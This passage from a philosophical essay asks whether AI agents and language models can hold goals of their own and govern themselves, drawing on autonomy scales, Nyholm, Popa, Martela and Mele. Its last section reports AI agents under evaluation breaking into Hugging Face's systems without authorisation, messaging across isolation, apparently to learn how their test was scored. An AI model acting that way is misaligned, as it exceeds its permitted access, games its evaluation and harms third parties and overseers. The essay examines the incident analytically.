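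So further training makes the assistant different from the other characters, since the model takes up the assistant's point of view even before it has to write the assistant's reply. A defender of the role-play reading can say that the assistant is still a character, but one the model has learned to play nearly all the time. The evidence does not refute this, since an actor who had played the same part for years might also notice when someone handed him a different script.

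But actors and novelists portray characters on purpose. Twain intended to write a novel, and we can distinguish his intentions from Huck's because he had aims apart from Huck's. If a language model has no aims apart from those of the characters it produces, it is not pretending in the way an actor does. The sceptic would do better to say that the model produces a character's words without anyone playing the character.

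On that view, the planned rhyme and the choice to switch are parts of a process that generates the behaviour of an imaginary agent. A functionalist will reply that the agent is not merely imaginary if the process contains states that function as the agent's beliefs, plans and preferences would, and these states control what the model writes. The experiments provide some evidence for such states, mostly for plans and beliefs, and rather little for preferences.

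## Whether a system with goals given by others can govern itself

If a language model had preferences, plans and beliefs, it would have them because people trained it, and it would usually be working on a task that somebody had set. The delivery robot is in a similar position. Someone at the depot chose the library as its destination, and someone else decided that it should deliver parcels. If self-government means directing one's conduct by one's own values or reasons, a machine whose goals all come from other people seems not to have it, however cleverly it pursues those goals.

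### Levels of autonomy

Many engineers would still call the robot highly autonomous, because it crosses town with nobody steering it. The car industry's standard scale for this, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it signals. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over in the conditions its makers designed it for, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. The standard avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced cars follow algorithms and their users' commands and do not govern themselves.

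Kevin Feng and his colleagues proposed a similar scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define each level by the role it leaves for the user.

| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and states preferences when the agent asks |
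| 4 | Approver | Approves risky steps and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent in an emergency |

Feng and his colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A company could move the same language-model agent from level 4 to level 5 by removing the points where it waits for permission. People would be delegating more to it, but it would not have gained any values. A low level also does not show that an agent cannot govern itself. A junior surgeon who needs a senior colleague's approval for each operation may govern herself as well as she will after her promotion.

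It can also be hard to say whether a system is autonomous or just does a lot automatically. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier gives the example of self-driving laboratories, where an AI system forms hypotheses and controls the robotic equipment that tests them. Such a laboratory seems autonomous compared with a machine that only carries out experiments a chemist has designed. But it may look like higher-level automation when compared with the chemist, because its equipment and training restrict what it can investigate.

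Margaret Boden, whose account Wheeler discusses in his chapter *Autonomy*, judges a system's autonomy by features of the system itself rather than by how much people delegate to it. She asks how far the system's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms organise themselves, and how far the system can reflect on them and change them. Simulated birds show self-organisation when they form a flock although each follows only three simple rules about its neighbours. Machines can have all of these features to some degree. Wheeler thinks that full autonomy also requires a life-plan of one's own, but he finds it difficult to say what makes a plan the agent's own.

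### Lovelace's remark

Perhaps a plan is an agent's own only if the agent originated it. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She said it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often took him by surprise. He thought people who believed machines could not surprise anyone were assuming that a person who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also asked who could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

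Turing's point about surprise is a good answer to the claim that machines cannot produce new results. Chess programs have long found moves that their programmers would never have thought of. But the programmers still chose winning as the goal, and surprising results don't show that a system has aims, since a pair of dice can surprise us too. Turing's remark about teaching is more relevant to self-government, because it suggests that people may not originate their aims in the required sense either.

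### Cars, children and supervisors

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that a self-driving car is a fairly sophisticated agent. It pursues the goal of reaching its destination, using a representation of the road, and follows traffic rules. It also defers to supervisors, such as a passenger who can take over or engineers who update its software. But it lacks what Nyholm calls responsible agency, because it can't discuss the reasons for and against what it does and then defend its conduct or change it.

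Nyholm compares a self-driving car to a small child. When a girl plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her, she is acting on her own, because playing was her idea. When her father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, the two of them are acting together, even if she does most of the work. The car is like the girl raking leaves. It does not choose to go to the grocery store, and designers and law-makers decide how carefully it must drive. So Nyholm thinks we should regard the car as taking part in a collaboration that people start, supervise and manage, rather than as acting independently.

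This view doesn't support premise 2, since the girl rakes the leaves on purpose even though the idea was her father's. It is more relevant to self-government, but an adult gardener who rakes where her employer tells her to can still govern herself, because she can ask whether the job is worth doing and has her own reasons for taking it. So the car may fail to govern itself because it can't consider its task in this way, rather than because it doesn't start the task on its own initiative.

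"Collaboration" may also be the wrong word. People who do something together normally intend to do it together, and the car may have no intentions about its passenger. In that case the passenger is using the car. Supervision also depends partly on what other people are doing. If the passenger fell asleep and the engineers went home, nobody would be supervising the car for a while, but it would be strange to say that it had started to govern itself, since nothing inside it would have changed.

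Van Lier applies Nyholm's view to language models. A user has to write a suitable prompt, check the result and correct it, so van Lier regards the model as a non-autonomous part of a larger agent that includes the user. This is a reasonable description of someone drafting a letter with a chatbot. It is less convincing for a language-model agent that works for hours from a single instruction, because there may be nobody checking the intermediate steps, although the instruction still comes from a person.

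Some people object that such a system never takes the initiative, since it does nothing until someone prompts it. List replies that it may exercise choice while active and be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long period and responds to threats nobody described to it in advance. He thinks such a drone could take the initiative, and that the ability to do so is a matter of degree.

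List's reply is convincing about when a system acts. Firefighters also wait for an alarm, and what they do at the fire is still their own action. But the drone watches the coastline because somebody assigned it that task, so the reply leaves open whether the task could be the drone's own goal.

### Whose goals they are

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that a system with goals given by others could not govern itself. Popa grants that AI systems can pursue goals and set themselves sub-goals, but holds that people set the higher-level goals these serve. For example, a program that monitors a patient's mental health may overestimate the risk of self-harm when the information is unclear, because its designers want to encourage people to seek help. Popa argues that we could not explain this from the workings of the software alone. Animals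 are different, because their goals of survival and reproduction do not come from a designer.

Machines also do things that their designers did not want. Popa discusses a rover that learns to explore Mars and falls into a hole, and a toy robot that learns to run around the flat and injures a child. The rover's fall defeats the purpose of exploring the planet. The toy entertains the child, as its makers intended, but breaks a further norm of safety. Popa says the designers should improve the design in both cases.

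This is a sensible view of who should answer for the accidents, which is Popa's main concern, but it works less well as an account of what a machine is aiming at. If a machine does what its designers want, we can say it is serving their goals, and if it does something else, we can say they designed it badly. On this view, nothing the machine did could count as evidence that it had a goal of its own.

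A thing's purpose for its maker can differ from what the thing is trying to do. A farmer might have a son because he wants an heir for the farm, while the son wants to be a dentist. The same can happen with a trained system. The developers of the CoinRun agent wanted it to collect a coin, but it learned to go to the far right of the level. So the developers' goals explain why they built the agent, but don't determine what it aims at.

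This is not enough to make going right the agent's own goal in the sense that self-government requires. The farmer's son can ask whether dentistry is worth the years of study, and he may give it up if he decides it isn't. There is no sign that the CoinRun agent could assess whether going right is worthwhile.

Conversely, someone can make another person's goal her own. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, whose views Tollon discusses, describe how machines carry out delegated tasks by comparing some AI systems to surrogates, such as a lawyer acting for a client. But a lawyer can refuse a case, decline to lie for her client and withdraw if he insists. She pursues his goal partly because she thinks people should have a lawyer, or because she wants the fee. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a machine can assess a goal it has been given, and whether its assessment affects what it does,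 than to ask who first thought of the goal.

### Martela's two agents

In 2025, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, argued that some AI agents built on language models already have free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day uncrewed aircraft. He concluded that both seem to meet List's three conditions. He thinks we have to assume that such agents have free will to understand and predict them.

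Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, is the more informative case because it has been built. Minecraft is an open-ended game in which players gather materials, make tools and explore. Earlier agents used a language model to break a task someone had given them into steps. *Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that picks its own next task based on what it has found and learned to do. If it has some wood, it might decide to make a pickaxe and then use it to mine stone. It writes a short program for each task and stores the ones that work for reuse.

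Voyager did not choose its long-term goal, which *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) gives as "discovering as many diverse things as possible". It can choose between looking for iron and exploring a cave, but it never evaluates whether discovering things is worthwhile. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes autonomy in means, which an agent can have while working towards a specified goal, from autonomy in ends, which it has if it generates its own goals. Voyager has a good deal of autonomy in means.

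Martela may be right that Voyager has free will as List defines it, since List's conditions do not require an agent to evaluate its ends. Frankfurt's wanton could meet them too. The fictional drone adds little, because it shows at most that a real drone of that kind would have free will. List is more cautious than Martela. He says he aims to set out criteria, not to claim that current systems meet them. He also dislikes Martela's term "functional free will", because it suggests a lesser version of physical free will, whereas for List free will exists only at the level of the agent.

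Martela himself says that an AI system has no moral compass unless someone programs one into it. If so, its basic values come from outside, and having free will is not enough to show that it governs itself.

### Revising a final goal

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a sub-goal because it serves another goal. If the delivery robot finds the bridge closed and heads for the underpass, it changes a sub-goal. It would revise its final goal if, for example, it decided that helping a lost child was more important than delivering the parcel, and not just because its instructions already ranked helping children higher.

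*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that List's account fails to draw this distinction. They separate three levels:

1. **Functional autonomy.** The system pursues fixed ends flexibly, without a person intervening as it works.
2. **Strong free will.** It can also revise its ultimate goals on the basis of values.
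3. **Moral responsibility.** It is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons, so others can praise or blame it.

They place all current AI systems at the first level. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* explains that, in their view, a system can reach the second only if it is conscious and can feel emotions such as guilt, pride and regret, because nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. They also worry that developers who can call a complex system free will blame it for harm the developers caused.

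The distinction between pursuing fixed ends and revising them is useful, as Voyager shows. The argument that revision requires consciousness is weaker. The critics rely partly on experiments by Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues, in which people's willingness to ascribe free will to robots depended on whether they thought the robots had such emotions. This is evidence of how people use the term "free will", but people could be wrong about what revising a goal requires. Someone may give up an ambition because she notices that it conflicts with two others, and noticing such a conflict may not require any feeling. The critics have a stronger case if valuing something means caring about it and caring is a pattern of emotions.

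They also misread List when they say that he treats an agent's higher-level states as convenient summaries with no causal power. His condition of causal control requires an agent's intentions to make the difference to what it does. A further objection, from the philosopher Robert Kane, is that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, but few people could show that they meet that requirement.

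Many writers on the future of AI think that a rational machine would never choose to change its final goal. A loving father would refuse a pill that would make him stop caring about his children and feel perfectly happy about it, because he would judge the pill by what he cares about now. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to collect stamps would predict that it would collect fewer if it dropped that goal, so it would have no reason to do so.

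In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig objects that this argument relies on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals and values. He argues that an AI system with general intelligence, meaning one that can understand many subjects, may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops.

Imagine a machine whose goal is to preserve a country's culture. At first it counts the books and paintings in storage. Later it learns that songs die out when nobody sings them, and that some customs survive only because each generation changes them. It then spends its time getting people to sing and leaves some of the storage rooms empty. If its idea of culture has changed so much that it no longer pursues what it originally pursued, it becomes hard to distinguish reinterpreting the goal from revising it. A sceptic could say that the machine has kept its goal and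 only found better ways to achieve it.

The stamp collector also has only one final goal, so it has no others by which to criticise that goal. A machine with several final goals might be able to question one of them in light of the others, as Watson thinks people do with their values.

A change of final goal counts as self-government only if the agent makes it for reasons it recognises. A memory fault could change a machine's goal without any such reasons, and so could a program that picked new goals at random. Totschnig's argument supports the possibility of an agent that meets this condition but doesn't show that any present system does. A language model can write a good essay on whether its goal is worthwhile, but for self-government the essay would have to affect what the model does next. In the experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model usually argued for an option it had earlier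 rejected once researchers had started its reply that way, which gives some reason to doubt that its arguments guide its choices.

### Brainwashing and upbringing

Even if a machine did evaluate its goals, it would use standards it got from training. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes a case that seems to show why this might be a problem. Ann and Beth are equally gifted philosophers, but Ann works far harder because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who study Ann and implant her values in Beth overnight. Beth wakes up wanting to do philosophy all day, considers this desire carefully and wholeheartedly approves of it.

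Beth now meets Frankfurt's conditions as well as Ann does. Mele denies that Beth is autonomous with respect to her new values, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life. They didn't give her reasons to value philosophy more, and she had no chance to resist.

Training a neural network looks similar in some ways. Developers adjust its internal numbers until it favours what they want, without having to persuade it. But an untrained network, unlike Beth, has no values to override, so its first training is more like a baby starting to acquire a character. If a trained model had stable preferences and could assess them, retraining it to want something else would be much closer to what the dean did to Beth.

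Derk Pereboom uses four cases to argue that such differences do not matter. In each, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons, approves of the desire he acts on and can respond to reasons. In the first case, neuroscientists directly produce his selfish reasoning as he deliberates. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to prevent it. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible when the neuroscientists manipulate him, and that no case differs from the next in a way that affects his responsibility. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the ordinary case either.

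Like the consequence argument, this one gives no reason to treat machines differently from people. It is also about moral responsibility, and someone may govern himself without being morally responsible.

Some compatibilists reply that Plum is responsible in every case, provided that he responds to reasons. They need not think that training takes away a machine's ownership of its goals. Other compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. One plausible difference is that the neuroscientists who interfere while Plum deliberates are governing him at that moment, whereas training is normally over before a model starts work. A researcher who inserts a pattern into a model's activations partway through a task, as Lindsey did with "bread", is more like those neuroscientists.

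People don't choose their upbringing either, and List uses a similar point against very demanding theories of free will. If free will required control over everything that shaped one's personality, preferences and beliefs, nobody could have it. A judge deciding whether a thief acted freely doesn't ask whether the thief controlled the whole process that formed his character.

This reply shows that we can't deny that a machine's goals are its own merely because training produced them. But it doesn't show that training is as harmless as an ordinary upbringing. Parents have limited influence over what their children value, and a teenager's friends, books and experiences can help her disagree with them. Developers can choose which behaviour to reward, test the result and retrain the system if they dislike it. A closer comparison is a child raised in a cult whose teachers prevented her from ever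 questioning what they taught her. If a system's training left it able to question its goals and change them for good reasons, it would matter much less that developers had originally supplied them.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models own what they produce. He argues that their outputs are neither commitments nor guided by reasons, because probabilities learned from data fully describe how the models work. That reason is not enough, since a full description of a person's neurons would not show that she had no commitments. But the way people use these models gives his conclusion some support. If a model promises something in one conversation and has no record of it in the next, the promise can't affect what it does there. An agent with a memory could store the promise, and researchers could test whether it kept it when breaking it would help with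 its current task.

### When agents exceed their instructions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks acted without its authorisation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack.

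The agents plainly had a great deal of operational autonomy. METR found that their attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. Knowing how a test is scored can help someone get a high score, so the break-in makes sense as a sub-goal of doing well in the test. On that reading, the agents were still pursuing a goal they had been given rather than one they had adopted in its place, and the people who set the test had failed to exclude a harmful way of pursuing it.

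Ward and colleagues' definition of intention suggests a way to check this. Researchers could repeat the test in a closed simulation and tell the agents from the start exactly how the scoring works. If the agents stopped attacking, that would be evidence that they had attacked to learn how the scoring worked. If they continued, the researchers would have to look for another aim. They might instead find that the attacks were an unintended result of training that the agents had never evaluated, like the CoinRun agent's habit of going right.

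Nyholm sets aside cases in which people lose control of a machine, and accepts that his account of collaboration may not apply to them. But a machine can be out of human control without governing itself, as a lorry is when its brakes fail on a hill. Popa would presumably treat the incident as a failure of design, and METR's finding about the scoring fits that view fairly well.

A self-governing agent doesn't have to disobey anyone. A lawyer who follows her client's instructions may govern herself better than an addict who breaks his own resolution. Some of the agents in the test did not join the attack, though that alone doesn't show why they held back. If one of them had seen that breaking in would improve its score but stayed out because it judged that it should, its restraint would have been better evidence of self-government than the attack was.
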